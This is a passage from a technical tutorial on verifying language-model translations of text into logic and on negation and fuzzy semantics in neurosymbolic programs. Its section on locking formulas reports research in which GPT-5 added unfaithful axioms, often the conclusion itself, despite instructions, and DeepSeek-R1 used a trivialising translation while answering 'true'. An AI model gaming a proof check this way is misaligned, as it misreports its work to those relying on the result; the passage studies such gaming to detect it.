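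The remedy is an ordinary program, separate from the language model, that runs the solver, stores the formulas with the solver's raw output, and compares that output with the answer in the final prose. If the language model writes $P$ for the contract clause and then says that $H$ follows, this check exposes the mismatch, because Z3 returns "neutral". The check doesn't detect $P'$, since Z3 does return "entailment" for it.

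### Lock the formulas before the proof

A language model that writes both the formulas and the proof could choose formulas that make the proof easy. Kim and colleagues call translation errors *formalization gaming* when they allow a proof that a faithful translation would not. They looked for it in the Lean answers that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote to 303 reasoning problems. Each problem gave a few premises in English and a conclusion to classify as true, false or uncertain.

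When the models wrote the formulas and the proof in one pass, the researchers found no systematic gaming. When the models could choose which answer to prove, they either reported uncertainty or answered "true" or "false", and 94 to 98 per cent of their "true" or "false" answers were right. The researchers then told the models which answer to prove, and in some runs hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. The models still often reported failure. A language model acting as judge examined 124 wrong answers from all these runs and found that 95 had faithful formulas. The formulas were unfaithful in 34.7 per cent of the wrong answers from runs with the hint (17 cases) and 16.0 per cent of those from the other runs (12 cases), so the hint may have had some effect, but the numbers are small.

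Kim and colleagues also tried a two-stage design, in which the model first translated the problem and then, in a separate call, had to prove the conclusion without changing the formulas. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs, despite the instruction. The researchers set aside two cases with faulty source problems and classified the other 105:

| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
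| Common knowledge missing from the premises | 17 |
| An invented fact | 13 |
| An axiom that contradicted the others | 12 |
| Another kind of error | 2 |
| Nothing unfaithful | 2 |

On some problems, GPT-5 added axioms in some runs but not in others. The runs with added axioms had more proof attempts on average (2.06 against 1.31), so GPT-5 seems to have added axioms as a fallback when its attempts to find a proof without them failed.

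A program that compares the formulas before and after the second stage detects every such addition. It has to allow one harmless change, since the model may put "not" in front of a conclusion to prove it false. An engineer can also prevent these additions by having the second stage generate only the proof and using software to attach it to the stored formulas.

DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the locked formulas. Its errors were already in those formulas, so the comparison can't detect them. In one problem, a premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. GPT-5 wrote the premise as a statement about a place and the conclusion as a statement about an event. It could not derive the conclusion from the premise, so it added the conclusion as an axiom, though it then reported "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 wrote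 the same formula for both. Its reasoning included the remark that this reading "would make the theorem trivial", but it still answered "true", which matches the dataset, and the judge also missed the error.

The premises contain no rule connecting medals won in a city with medals won at the event held there, so the answer would be "neutral" under the strict definition of entailment. The dataset's answer relies on knowledge that most readers supply without noticing.

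In the faulty contract formula $P'$, as in DeepSeek-R1's error, a premise is written as the conclusion, and locking doesn't reveal this. The solver could also check whether any single axiom is equivalent to the conclusion. A match isn't always an error, because some texts state their conclusion outright, but it shows a reviewer which sentence to compare with the source.

Locking also reduced accuracy, from between 70 and 87 per cent in one pass to between 59 and 76 per cent in the two-stage runs. The second stage could not send a bad translation back for correction. A practical system should allow that and repeat the comparison after each revision.

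### Try to prove the opposite as well

If a text is consistent and its translation is faithful, a solver cannot prove both a conclusion and its opposite. Kim and colleagues used this as a test by running each problem twice, once with the instruction to prove the conclusion true and once with the instruction to prove it false. Both proofs succeeded for 7 to 11 of the 203 problems from one dataset, depending on the model and the prompt. Many of these failures came from faults in the dataset. For example, one story includes the premise that James works in the lab, followed by the premise that he doesn't. After the researchers excluded eight faulty problems, 0 to 4 double proofs remained.

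The two runs in this experiment each had their own translation, so a double proof could mean that the translations differed. If the formulas are locked, a double proof means that the axioms contradict each other. Every statement follows from contradictory axioms, so a system that tries only to prove the expected answer will then always succeed. An engineer who runs both solver tests for the contract clause needs no extra run for this check, which is the last row of the table of solver results.

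This test can't find an error that consistently favours one answer. The solver can prove neither $H$ nor its opposite from $P$, and only $H$ from $P'$, so both translations pass.

Repeating the translation can reveal other errors. In the two-stage runs, the models translated "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" with "there exists" in one run and "for all" in another. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, since a model may make the same natural mistake every time.

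### Translate back and compare

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, developed a way to check a formula without a correct one to compare it with. A language model translates a rule $x$ into a formula $y$, translates $y$ back into an English sentence $x'$ without seeing the original, and then translates $x'$ into a second formula $y'$. The rule passes if Z3 shows that $y$ and $y'$ are equivalent, meaning they can never differ in truth value. Both formulas need the same vocabulary for this comparison, so the researchers prepared a fixed list of symbols for each field, with close to 200 predicates.

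The tests covered 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas statutes, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. On the first attempt, between 44.7 and 67.1 per cent of the rules passed, depending on the model and the type of rule. When a rule failed, the model tried to identify the first faulty translation step and redid the work from there, up to three times. This raised the pass rate to between 78.9 and 85.7 per cent. GPT-5.2 was poor at finding the faulty step and nearly always picked the first one, mostly because it was prompted to check that step first. When Claude found the errors and GPT-5.2 corrected them, 90.7 per cent of the traffic rules and 94.7 per cent of the hunting and fishing rules passed.

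Amrollahi and colleagues tested how informative a pass is by using another, smaller language model to compare each original rule with its back-translation. After repair, the smaller model classified the two sentences as unrelated or contradictory for about 15 per cent of passing rules, and for a share 1.4 to 2.5 times as large among failing rules. The share among passing rules was the same before any repair, so repeated attempts to satisfy the check had not made a pass less informative. The smaller model makes mistakes on legal text, so some of the 15 per cent are probably false alarms.

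One of the researchers also judged 25 formulas without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful, as were 8 of the 11 that had failed. The other 4 had only minor errors. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. A formula that fails may still be correct, because the error may be in one of the two later translations.

The method's main weakness is that it misses errors that survive translation into English and back. The faulty formula $P'$ becomes the sentence "The recipient may use confidential information only for purposes stated in the agreement", which a model will naturally translate back into $P'$. Z3 then finds the two formulas equivalent, so the clause passes.

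For this clause, the back-translation into English is more useful than the solver's result. A lawyer who compares it with the original contract will see that "for which it was disclosed" has become "stated in the agreement", and can object without reading any logic. A system should therefore display the back-translation even for rules that pass.

The method also treats each rule in isolation. If another clause defines the purpose of disclosure, a translation of this clause alone can't include that definition.

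### Derive the logic from the grammar

A check that relies on a second translation by a language model can repeat the first one's mistakes. Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, avoid this by deriving formulas from the sentence without a language model. Their system parses the sentence with the English Resource Grammar, a large set of rules written by linguists. It then works out the possible scopes of words such as "every", "a" and "not", and converts each reading into a formula by fixed rules. "Every student saw a teacher", for example, has two readings:

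$$\forall x\,\big(\text{student}(x) \rightarrow \exists y\,(\text{teacher}(y) \land \text{saw}(x,y))\big)$$

$$\exists y\,\big(\text{teacher}(y) \land \forall x\,(\text{student}(x) \rightarrow \text{saw}(x,y))\big)$$

In the first reading, each student may have seen a different teacher, and in the second they all saw the same one. The system certifies a language model's formula if Z3 finds it equivalent to any of the readings. It rejects the formula only if it has searched all the readings it can handle and none matches. Otherwise, it abstains.

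Clark and Katz built a test of 2,000 long sentences, each paired with a formula, and put one error in half of the formulas. Their system classified all 2,000 correctly, while the best language model judge got 74.4 per cent right. The judges were small models from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a current model could do. The same models also wrote formulas for four sets of sentences, and the system's verdicts on these formulas matched the reference answers at least 99.7 per cent of the time.

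This accuracy comes with lower coverage. In three reasoning tests, the researchers let a solver answer a question only if the system had certified every sentence involved. All the answers were correct, but a single uncertified sentence blocked a question, so the solver could answer only 25.5, 56.7 and 70.2 per cent of the questions.

The system also certified 52 formulas that differed from the reference. In 42 of them, it accepted "not all A are B" as a translation of sentences such as "As are not B", which people normally take to mean that no A is B. The grammar allows both readings. A certificate therefore shows that the formula is a possible reading, but the parties to a contract may dispute which reading they agreed to.

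The standard system would probably abstain on the disclosure clause, because the English it supports excludes modal verbs such as "shall" and most relative clauses, including "for which it was disclosed". If it did cover the clause, $P'$ should fail, because the system matches symbols to words in the sentence and no word in the clause corresponds to `stated`. An engineer could rewrite the clause in simpler English, but the certificate would then apply to the rewritten version, and somebody would still have to compare that version with the contract.

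Clark and Katz used a language model to help write conversion rules for each of their datasets, then tested those rules and fixed them before the evaluation. Other fields need preparation too, and contracts would need their own set of conversion rules.

### Show a person the missing assumption

Even a faithful translation doesn't settle how much background knowledge a reader may bring to the text. Wang and colleagues took a public dataset whose labels reflected ordinary legal interpretation and relabelled part of it under the strict definition. They changed 71 labels from entailment to neutral, 18 from contradiction to neutral, and 20 in other ways. Most of the original labels they changed were reasonable legal readings but depended on information that wasn't in the clause.

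Two annotators agreed on 81 per cent of the labels and disagreed mostly over whether a conclusion was entailed or neutral. When language models answered directly from the text, they tended to label too many conclusions as entailed because they filled in missing assumptions without reporting them.

Wang and colleagues propose giving this decision to lawyers in a form that they can handle. When the solver returns "neutral", the system would look for the smallest set of added assumptions that changes the answer, and ask a lawyer whether to accept it. If $C$ is a list of candidate assumptions, the system looks for the smallest set $A$ from that list for which

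$$P \land A \text{ can be true, and } P \land A \land \neg H \text{ cannot.}$$

For the disclosure clause, one assumption is enough:

$$A:\ \forall i,p\ \big[\text{disclosed}(i,p) \rightarrow \text{stated}(p)\big]$$

The assumption is that the other party discloses information only for purposes stated in the agreement. The solver can then derive `disclosed` from `used` by the clause, and `stated` from `disclosed` by the assumption. The lawyer now has to check whether the agreement defines the purpose of disclosure and whether the definition covers every disclosure. If it does, the lawyer accepts the assumption, which appears in the trace as a separate line that others can challenge. If the parties also exchange information for other reasons, as with the customer list and the merger, the answer stays "neutral".

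The smallest set of assumptions isn't always sensible. Adding the conclusion $H$ as an assumption would change the answer by itself, but it would repeat what GPT-5 did in 59 cases. Assuming that the recipient never uses any confidential information would also be enough to change the answer. The engineer has to exclude candidates like these and show the lawyer all the smallest sets that remain, because the solver can't determine which is plausible. The search is also limited to assumptions on the candidate list, which would most likely come from a language model.

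Wang and colleagues present this as future work and have not tried it with lawyers. A trial could include some assumptions that another clause of the contract contradicts and measure how often lawyers accept them.

The lawyer sees the question only if the translation was faithful. With $P'$, the solver returns "entailment" at once, so there is no missing assumption to show. A lawyer should therefore see the back-translated clause beside the original even when the solver returns a definite answer.

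## Choosing how the program treats missing facts

A rule that faithfully translates its source can still lead to the wrong action, because engines treat unstated facts differently. In the contract example, Z3 left these facts open, whereas Prolog would have treated them as false. Engines can draw different conclusions from the same rules when they have different *semantics*, or definitions of what follows from a program.

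### A school bus at a railway crossing

The standard example comes from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research. A school bus may cross a railway line if no train is approaching. A programmer could write this in two ways:

```
cross :- not train.      % version A
cross :- -train.         % version B
```

In version A, `not` is negation as failure, so `not train` holds when the program can't derive `train`. In version B, the minus sign is *explicit negation*, so `-train` means there is no train and holds only if a fact or rule supports it. Aguado, Cabalar and colleagues paraphrase version A as "you can cross if you have no information on a train coming" and describe version B as safer.

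Suppose a sensor on a railway line supplies the fact `train` when a train is approaching and `-train` when the line is clear. A broken sensor supplies neither fact.

| Sensor | Line | Fact | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Clear | `-train` | cross | cross |
| Working | Train approaching | `train` | stay | stay |
| Dead | Clear | none | cross | stay |
| Dead | Train approaching | none | cross | stay |

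Tests with a working sensor can't tell the two versions apart. With a dead one, version A sends the bus across whether or not a train is coming, and the trace gives no warning:

```
cross :-
    not train.     % nothing supports it
```

The trace is the same when the sensor works and the line is clear. Version B's trace would cite `-train`, which an investigator could look up in the sensor's log.

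According to the Georgia Department of Driver Services' *Railroad-highway Crossings*, bus drivers should not try to cross unless they can see far enough down the track to be certain that no train is coming. Only version B fits this rule, but version A is the better choice in other fields.

### The closed-world assumption

Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, uses an airline's database as an example. If it has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, a clerk concludes that the flight doesn't go there. The closed-world assumption turns this habit into a rule. For a database $D$, it adds the negation of every simple statement $A$ that $D$ doesn't prove:

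$$D \cup \{\neg A : D \nvdash A\}$$

Assuming that missing facts are false can avoid the need to list many negative facts. Reiter gives an example database of four teachers and three students, with four facts about who teaches whom. Without the assumption, the question "who does not teach student B?" has no answer until somebody adds the eight missing negative facts. In real databases, negative facts usually far outnumber positive ones.

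Reiter warns that the assumption "presumes total knowledge" of the domain. A patient's allergy record rarely meets that condition. The field for penicillin may be blank because the patient has no allergy, because nobody asked, or because the patient arrived unconscious. Consider this rule:

```
give(penicillin) :- infection, not allergic(penicillin).
```

It prescribes penicillin in all three cases.

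The closed-world assumption can also contradict the record. Suppose a patient has a reaction after taking penicillin and ibuprofen together, so the doctor writes that the patient is allergic to one or the other. Neither allergy can be proved from the database, so the assumption makes both false, which contradicts the doctor's note. Reiter showed that this contradiction can't arise in a consistent database if none of its statements has an "or" between conclusions. But if a programmer avoids the contradiction by leaving out the note, the program will prescribe both drugs without warning.

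### Negation as failure and completion

The closed-world assumption is about the domain, while negation as failure is a procedure. Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, states the procedure as a rule of inference that lets an engine conclude "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. The engine can draw that conclusion only after the search ends.

Clark justified the procedure by reading each program as shorthand for a stronger one, its *completion*. If the rules for a statement $a$ have the bodies $b_1, \dots, b_n$, the completion replaces "if" with "if and only if":

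$$a \leftrightarrow b_1 \lor \dots \lor b_n$$

A statement without any rules or facts becomes $a \leftrightarrow \text{false}$. For version A with a dead sensor, the completion is

$$\text{train} \leftrightarrow \text{false}, \qquad \text{cross} \leftrightarrow \neg\,\text{train}$$

The first formula is a flat denial that a train is coming, which no one at the crossing has any grounds to make.

Clark proved that whatever negation as failure concludes also follows from the completion. Jaffar and colleagues (1983), in *Completeness of the Negation as Failure Rule*, proved the converse for programs whose rules contain no negation. The completion therefore spells out what a reader must believe to accept a conclusion based on failure, and an engineer can show it to an expert.

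Completion treats a program's rules, as well as its facts, as complete. If a medical program derives `fever` from flu and from malaria, its completion implies that nothing else causes fever. A doctor might approve both rules but would reject that implication.

### Lists of objects and names

In *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory* (1981), Reiter sets out two further assumptions used in databases. *Domain closure* means that only the objects in the database exist. *Unique names* means that different names stand for different things.

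The assumption that different names refer to different things can fail in a hospital. Paracetamol and acetaminophen are the same drug. If a patient's record lists an allergy to acetaminophen and the doctor orders paracetamol, `not allergic(paracetamol)` wrongly succeeds, even though the record is complete.

Each assumption suits some domains and not others:

| Assumption | What it requires | A domain that meets it | A domain that does not |
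|---|---|---|---|
| Closed world | Every true fact is in the program or follows from it | A full flight timetable | A patient's allergy record |
| Negation as failure | A failed search means that the statement is false | A control panel whose operator reports every switch that is up | The same panel when the operator stops halfway |
| Completion | The rules cover every way a statement can be true | The ways to give check in chess | The causes of fever |
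| Explicit negation | Somebody records negative findings | Laboratory tests | A timetable, which omits flights that don't exist |
| Domain closure | The list of objects is complete | The seats in a theatre | The children on a school bus, if one has brought a friend |
| Unique names | No object has two names | The squares of a chessboard | Drugs |

The example of the panel of switches comes from the textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, which notes that the default works only if a switch is left out because it is down, not because its position is unknown.

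A programmer doesn't have to make the same choice for the whole program. This rule closes the world for flights alone:

```
-connects(F, X, Y) :- flight(F), city(X), city(Y), not connects(F, X, Y).
```

Without a similar rule for allergies, a missing allergy stays unknown.

### Answer sets, step by step

Completion is one way to give `not` a meaning. Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming*, proposed another in 1988, which most answer set solvers now use. It tests a guess $M$, a set of statements that might be the true ones:

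1. Delete every rule that contains `not B` for some statement `B` in $M$.
2. Delete the remaining `not` conditions from the other rules. The result is the *reduct*, which has no negation left.
3. Start from the facts of the reduct and add the heads of rules whose bodies are true, until nothing changes.
4. If the result is exactly $M$, then $M$ is an answer set.

In this example, version A runs with a dead sensor and a second rule, `wait :- train.` The guess being tested, {`cross`}, does not contain `train`, so step 1 deletes nothing and step 2 turns the first rule into the fact `cross.` Step 3 derives {`cross`}, which matches the guess.

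The guess {`train`, `wait`} contains `train`, so step 1 deletes the crossing rule. Only `wait :- train.` remains, and step 3 derives nothing from it. The guess fails because nothing in the program supports `train`. Answer sets never contain unsupported statements, so the closed-world assumption is built into them.

For programs with explicit negation, the same test treats `-train` as one more statement, and a consistent answer set can't contain both `train` and `-train`.

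### Two programs that separate the semantics

The *well-founded semantics*, which Allen Van Gelder and colleagues introduced in 1988, uses three values: true, false and unknown. A statement is true once all the conditions of one of its rules are met, and false once every rule that could support it has failed or depends on other unsupported statements. All other statements are unknown.

Two tiny programs show how the three approaches differ:

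```
% Program 1          % Program 2
p :- not q.          p :- p.
q :- not p.
```

| Semantics | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Exactly one of `p` and `q` is true, but either could be | `p` could be true or false |
| Answer sets | Two: {`p`} and {`q`} | One, the empty set, so `p` is false |
| Well-founded | `p` and `q` are both unknown | `p` is false |

In Program 1, let `p` mean that the bus crosses and `q` that it waits. A solver that stops at its first answer set may return {`p`}, with the explanation that the bus crosses because it isn't waiting, but it could as easily return {`q`}. The explanation gives no reason to cross rather than wait, since the rules permit both actions and favour neither. The donkey that might be sold or become a musician follows the same pattern. Gelfond and Lifschitz originally applied their semantics only to programs with exactly one answer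 set. Later programmers used multiple answer sets to represent different solutions of a problem, such as alternative routes.

The well-founded result, "unknown", is a more accurate explanation of a single decision because it shows that the rules don't settle it. But it can be too cautious. If we add the rules `log :- p.` and `log :- q.`, so that the bus records whatever it does, both answer sets contain `log`, but the well-founded semantics leaves it unknown because it leaves `p` and `q` unknown.

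In Program 2, let `p` mean that a train is approaching. A loop like this can arise when two signal boxes each repeat the other's report. Under completion, $p \leftrightarrow p$ holds whether `p` is true or false, so a system could accept that a train is approaching with only that claim itself as support. The other two semantics reject this circular support and make `p` false. A reader should take that to mean "no independent evidence of a train", which may not be enough to conclude that the track is clear.

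This affects some systems that combine rules with networks. The matrix method in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* uses *supported models*, which require only that each true statement has a rule with a true body. The set {`p`} meets that requirement for Program 2 because `p` supports itself. An engineer should check for such loops before trusting a trace from one of these systems.

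A third program, `p :- not p.`, has no answer sets, and its completion, $p \leftrightarrow \neg p$, is a contradiction. Adding this rule to a working program that doesn't otherwise mention `p` removes all of that program's answer sets, so even conclusions unrelated to `p` are lost. The well-founded semantics makes only `p` unknown and keeps the other conclusions.

All three semantics agree on programs without loops, in which no statement depends on itself, so an engineer should check for loops first. Even without loops, the choice between `not train` and `-train` still matters. Version A has no loop, and with a dead sensor it derives `cross` under all three semantics. Even the well-founded semantics makes `train` false rather than unknown here, because "unknown" results from rules that depend on each other, and a missing fact doesn't create such a dependence.

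### When a network supplies the facts

A concept extractor can fail on a single image while appearing to work normally, which makes the fault harder to detect than a dead sensor. If it gives `train` a value of 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5, the program receives no `train` fact, `not train` succeeds and the bus crosses. The network's output was closer to "possibly a train" than to "no train", but the missed detection appears in the trace as a known absence.

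Suppose the bus approaches the crossing 1,000 times, 50 of them with a train coming. The network misses 10 per cent of the trains and raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of the clear approaches. The condition `not train` holds 936 times and is wrong in 5 of them, or about 0.5 per cent. In fog, the network might miss half the trains, and the condition would be wrong 25 times out of 956, or 2.6 per cent. The traces would look the same in both kinds of weather. If a rule has ten negated conditions, each independently wrong 0.5 per cent of the time, at least one is wrong in about 5 per cent of cases.

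Not every missed detection is dangerous. For the earlier driving program with the ambulance and the police officer, an engineer can count how many times `not` appears between each symbol and `go`:

| Missed symbol | Number of `not`s | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| `green_light` | 0 | The car stops needlessly |
| `pedestrian` | 1 | The car goes when it should wait |
| `ambulance` | 1 | The car goes when it should wait |
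| `waved_on` | 2 | The car waits needlessly |

A missed detection can cause the action if there is an odd number of negations between the symbol and the action, but can only prevent it if the number is even. False detections have the opposite effects. If some routes from the symbol to the action have an odd number of negations and others an even number, either error can cause or prevent the action. Counting the negations takes a few minutes and shows which detectors need high recall.

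Keeping the network's soft values solves only part of the problem. If the network gives a statement the value $v$, the matrix method gives its negation $1 - v$. An output of 0.4 for `train` gives `not train` 0.6, which at least shows doubt. But if mud covers the camera and the network outputs 0.02, `not train` gets 0.98. With only a single number, the program can't distinguish strong evidence of a clear line from no evidence at all.

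Some explanation tools don't show the gap at all. Trieu's *Research Summary* explains that when answer set solvers prepare a program, they remove statements that are always false, so earlier tools that worked from the prepared version couldn't show them. The statement `train` is one of these if no fact or rule supports it. Trieu's xASP avoids the problem by building the explanation before this simplification. Its successor, xASP2, also distinguishes statements that are false under the well-founded semantics from those merely assumed false, as Eiter and colleagues describe. That separates Program 1's arbitrary choices from settled conclusions, but a missed train would still appear among the settled ones.

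### Making room for "unknown"

One remedy is to give the network two thresholds. Above 0.9 the program receives `train`, below 0.1 it receives `-train`, and in between it receives neither. The rules then need to cover the third case. Slota, Baláž and Leite, in *On Strong and Default Negation in Logic Program Updates (Extended Version)*, give a program that does:

```
cross  :- -train.
wait   :- train.
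listen :- not train, not -train.
```

This also causes more delay. Suppose the network gives values between 0.1 and 0.5 to four of the five trains it missed and to 90 of the clear approaches. The bus now drives in front of one train instead of five, but it stops to listen 90 times when it could have crossed.

Two thresholds don't help with the muddy camera, because 0.02 is below both. For that, the program needs evidence that it would have detected a train if there had been one:

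```
-train :- sensor_ok, clear_view, not train.
```

This rule makes the closed-world assumption only while the sensor is working and the view is clear, much as the Georgia guidance requires drivers to see far enough. `cross` depends on both new symbols without negation, so the bus stays where it is if either is missing. However, somebody has to build and test a detector for `clear_view`, and the bus can still cross when the network misses a train in good visibility.

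Explicit negation also makes contradictions possible. Slota and colleagues describe two sensors that monitor the same condition, one of which breaks, so that the program receives both a statement and its explicit negation. The program then has no answer set, and the engineer gets neither a decision nor a trace. To avoid this, a programmer can record the reports as separate symbols and add a rule for conflicts:

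```
wait :- reports_train, reports_clear.
```

Explicit negation also needs care when facts change. Once a train has passed, the update should withdraw `train` and leave it unknown whether another is coming until the sensor reports again. Slota and colleagues point out that if the update replaced `train` with `-train`, the bus would cross even if a second train was coming.

An engineer can leave the existing rules unchanged and add the choice rule `{train} :- not sensor_ok.`, which lets `train` be either true or false when the sensor is dead. With version A, this gives two answer sets, one with `cross` and one with `train`. If the bus acts only on conclusions that appear in every answer set, it stays. But $n$ independent unknowns produce $2^n$ combinations, so 20 of them produce more than a million. Rader and Russo (2025), in *A Survey of Neurosymbolic Answer Set Programming*, add that hundreds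 of thousands of answer sets can leave a network with little useful signal to learn from.

The program can also abstain and pass the decision to a person. The Georgia guidance tells drivers to call their dispatcher if they suspect a faulty signal and no police officer is present. This works if somebody answers and the bus can safely wait. A car moving at speed can't wait for advice, so its designer has to choose an action for the unknown case. The trace should then show that the car took that action because it lacked information.

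### Questions for a domain expert

An engineer can't settle these choices from the program alone. The following questions avoid logical notation, and each answer bears on a particular choice.

- **When this entry is blank, what could that mean, and how often does each reason occur?** If there is any common reason other than "no", the program shouldn't use `not` on that symbol by itself.
- **What do people in your field do when they don't know?** A court acquits unless the prosecution proves guilt, so `acquit :- not proved_guilty.` is right even when nobody knows what happened. A bus driver stays put.
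- **Does anybody record negative results?** If not, the program will have no source for explicit negation, and somebody will have to start recording them.
- **Are these all the ways it can happen?** The engineer should show the expert the completed rule, with "only if" written out.
- **Could something be missing from this list, or appear under two names?** If so, conditions such as "no child is left on the bus" need a physical check.
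- **Which is worse, acting when you shouldn't or failing to act when you should?** The answer helps to set the two thresholds.
- **If two reports conflict, which one do you believe, and what do you do in the meantime?**
- **Once the event is over, do you know that the danger has passed, or do you have to look again?** If people look again, the program should withdraw the old fact without asserting its opposite.
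- **If the rules allow two different actions, is either acceptable?** If not, a rule is missing, and the expert may be able to supply it.

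## Choosing how the program combines uncertain symbols

A network rarely gives a symbol a value of exactly 0 or 1. A program can round the value at a threshold or use the unrounded value in its rules. Using the unrounded value preserves more information but can allow leakage, and it requires arithmetic for "and" and "or". The right arithmetic depends on how the symbols are related in the scene, so the network's outputs don't determine it.

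### One image, two decisions

Suppose the network gives `pedestrian` a value of 0.7 and `red_light` 0.2, and the car stops if the combined value for `stop` exceeds 0.75. Three pairs of formulas are common:

| Formulas | Pedestrian or red light | Pedestrian and red light | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 1 − (0.3 × 0.8) = 0.76 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | stop |
| Maximum and minimum | 0.7 | 0.2 | go |
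| Bounded sum | min(1, 0.7 + 0.2) = 0.9 | max(0, 0.7 + 0.2 − 1) = 0 | stop |

The image, the network and the rules are the same in every row.

If the values are probabilities, the right answer depends on how often the two symbols are true together. An engineer who doesn't know that can only give limits. For statements $A$ and $B$ with probabilities $p$ and $q$,

$$\max(p,q) \;\le\; P(A \text{ or } B) \;\le\; \min(1,\, p+q)$$

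$$\max(0,\, p+q-1) \;\le\; P(A \text{ and } B) \;\le\; \min(p,q)$$

The probability of `stop` is therefore between 0.7 and 0.9, and the probability of both symbols together is between 0 and 0.2. For "or", the maximum gives the lower limit, the bounded sum gives the upper limit, and assuming independence gives a value between them. For "and", the minimum gives the upper limit and the bounded sum gives the lower limit.

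Each pair of formulas is correct in some situations. If the light turns red only when a pedestrian has pressed the button and is waiting, a red light adds no new reason to stop, and the maximum is correct. If the image contains one red blur that is either a person's coat or a traffic light, the two possibilities exclude each other, and the bounded sum is correct. Assuming independence is correct if the doubts have separate causes, such as a shadow on the pavement and glare on the light. Only the doubt that remains after seeing the image matters, so the values can be independent even in a city where most pedestrians cross at red lights.

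A real car would need a much lower threshold, since 0.75 makes sense only if a needless stop is three times as harmful as a failure to stop. With a lower threshold, the three methods would still disagree, but on different images. For example, if the threshold is 0.1 and both symbols have a value of 0.06, the car stops under independence (0.116) and the bounded sum (0.12) but not under the maximum (0.06).

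### Probability, degrees of truth and possibility

In a probabilistic system such as DeepProbLog, every symbol is either true or false. An assignment of truth values to all the symbols is called a *possible world*, and the program adds up the probabilities of the worlds in which the car should stop. Ordinary logic holds within each world, so *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) describes probability as a layer on top of true-or-false logic.

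Fuzzy logic replaces true and false with degrees of truth. It suits vague statements such as "the pedestrian is near the kerb", which may be 0.7 true even when the pedestrian's exact position is known. *Learning Nonlinear Loop Invariants with Gated Continuous Logic Networks (Extended Version)* (2020) lists the conditions that a formula for "and", called a *t-norm*, must satisfy: combining $x$ with 1 gives $x$, combining it with 0 gives 0, order and grouping don't matter, and raising one value never lowers the result. These conditions fix the result when either value is 0 or 1, but allow different formulas for values in between. The three pairs of formulas in the table all qualify, and are called product, Gödel and Łukasiewicz logic.

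Many systems use fuzzy logic for statements that are uncertain rather than vague, a practice that *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* calls relatively naive. *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) describes a statement's value as the system's degree of confidence that the statement is true. A reader could easily take this value for a probability, but the formulas need not treat it as one.

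Possibility theory uses two numbers. The *possibility* $\Pi(A)$ measures how far the evidence allows $A$, and the *necessity* $N(A)$ measures how certain $A$ is:

$$N(A) = 1 - \Pi(\text{not } A), \qquad \Pi(A \text{ or } B) = \max(\Pi(A), \Pi(B))$$

*Π-NeSy* (Baaj and Marquis, 2025) converts a network's probabilities into possibilities by raising the most likely value to 1, so 0.9 and 0.1 become 1 and 0.1. In the driving example, `pedestrian` has possibility 1 and its absence 0.3, while `red_light` has possibility 0.2 and its absence 1. The possibility of `stop` is 1. The car may go only if there is no pedestrian and no red light, and the system takes the minimum for "and", so the possibility of going is 0.3. The necessity of `stop` is 1 minus that, or 0.7. If the threshold for stopping is 0.75, the range from 0.7 to 1 doesn't settle whether the car should stop, and the engineer has to decide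 which end to use.

This approach takes little computation, whereas finding exact probabilities can require summing over exponentially many worlds. It also allows uncertain rules, such as one whose conclusion is only 0.5 certain when its conditions hold. It can represent ignorance by giving both a statement and its opposite a possibility of 1. But Baaj and Marquis train their network on labelled symbols. The conversion also can't add evidence that the network's score lacks, so a muddy camera would still make the absence of a train look almost certain.

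### When equivalent rules give different answers

The stopping program has an equivalent form that checks for a red light only if there is no pedestrian:

```
stop :- pedestrian.
stop :- not pedestrian, red_light.
```

With true-or-false symbols, both forms always give the same answer. With the values 0.7 and 0.2, they may not:

| Method | Original rules | Equivalent rules |
|---|---|---|
| Possible worlds, independent symbols | 0.76 | 0.76 |
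| Product logic | 0.76 | 0.718 |
| Gödel logic | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Łukasiewicz logic | 0.9 | 0.7 |

In product logic, the second rule has the value 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and "or" gives 0.7 + 0.06 − (0.7 × 0.06) = 0.718. The car now goes, because the formula treats the two rules as independent even though they can never both apply. The possible-worlds calculation adds 0.7 and 0.06, which gives the same answer as before.

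*From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces the difference to possible worlds assigning truth to symbols and fuzzy logic assigning degrees of truth to formulas. In fuzzy logic, the way a programmer writes a formula can therefore affect its value. The survey adds that some probabilistic systems have the same problem because they attach probabilities to proofs. Gödel logic avoids this problem but has others. For example, it gives "there is a pedestrian or there isn't" a value of 0.7 rather than 1.

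### Training with fuzzy rules

In a Logic Tensor Network, neural networks supply the values of the symbols, and training adjusts them to make a set of fuzzy rules as true as possible. For a rule that should hold for every image, the system combines its values $u_1, \dots, u_n$ on the individual images. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) gives the formula as

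$$1 - \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (1-u_i)^k\Big)^{1/k}$$

where $k \ge 1$ sets the strictness. Suppose a rule has the value 1 on three images and 0.2 on a fourth. Its overall value is 0.8 for $k = 1$ and 0.6 for $k = 2$, and it approaches 0.2 as $k$ grows. With a low $k$, a rule can score well overall while the network breaks it badly in a rare kind of scene.

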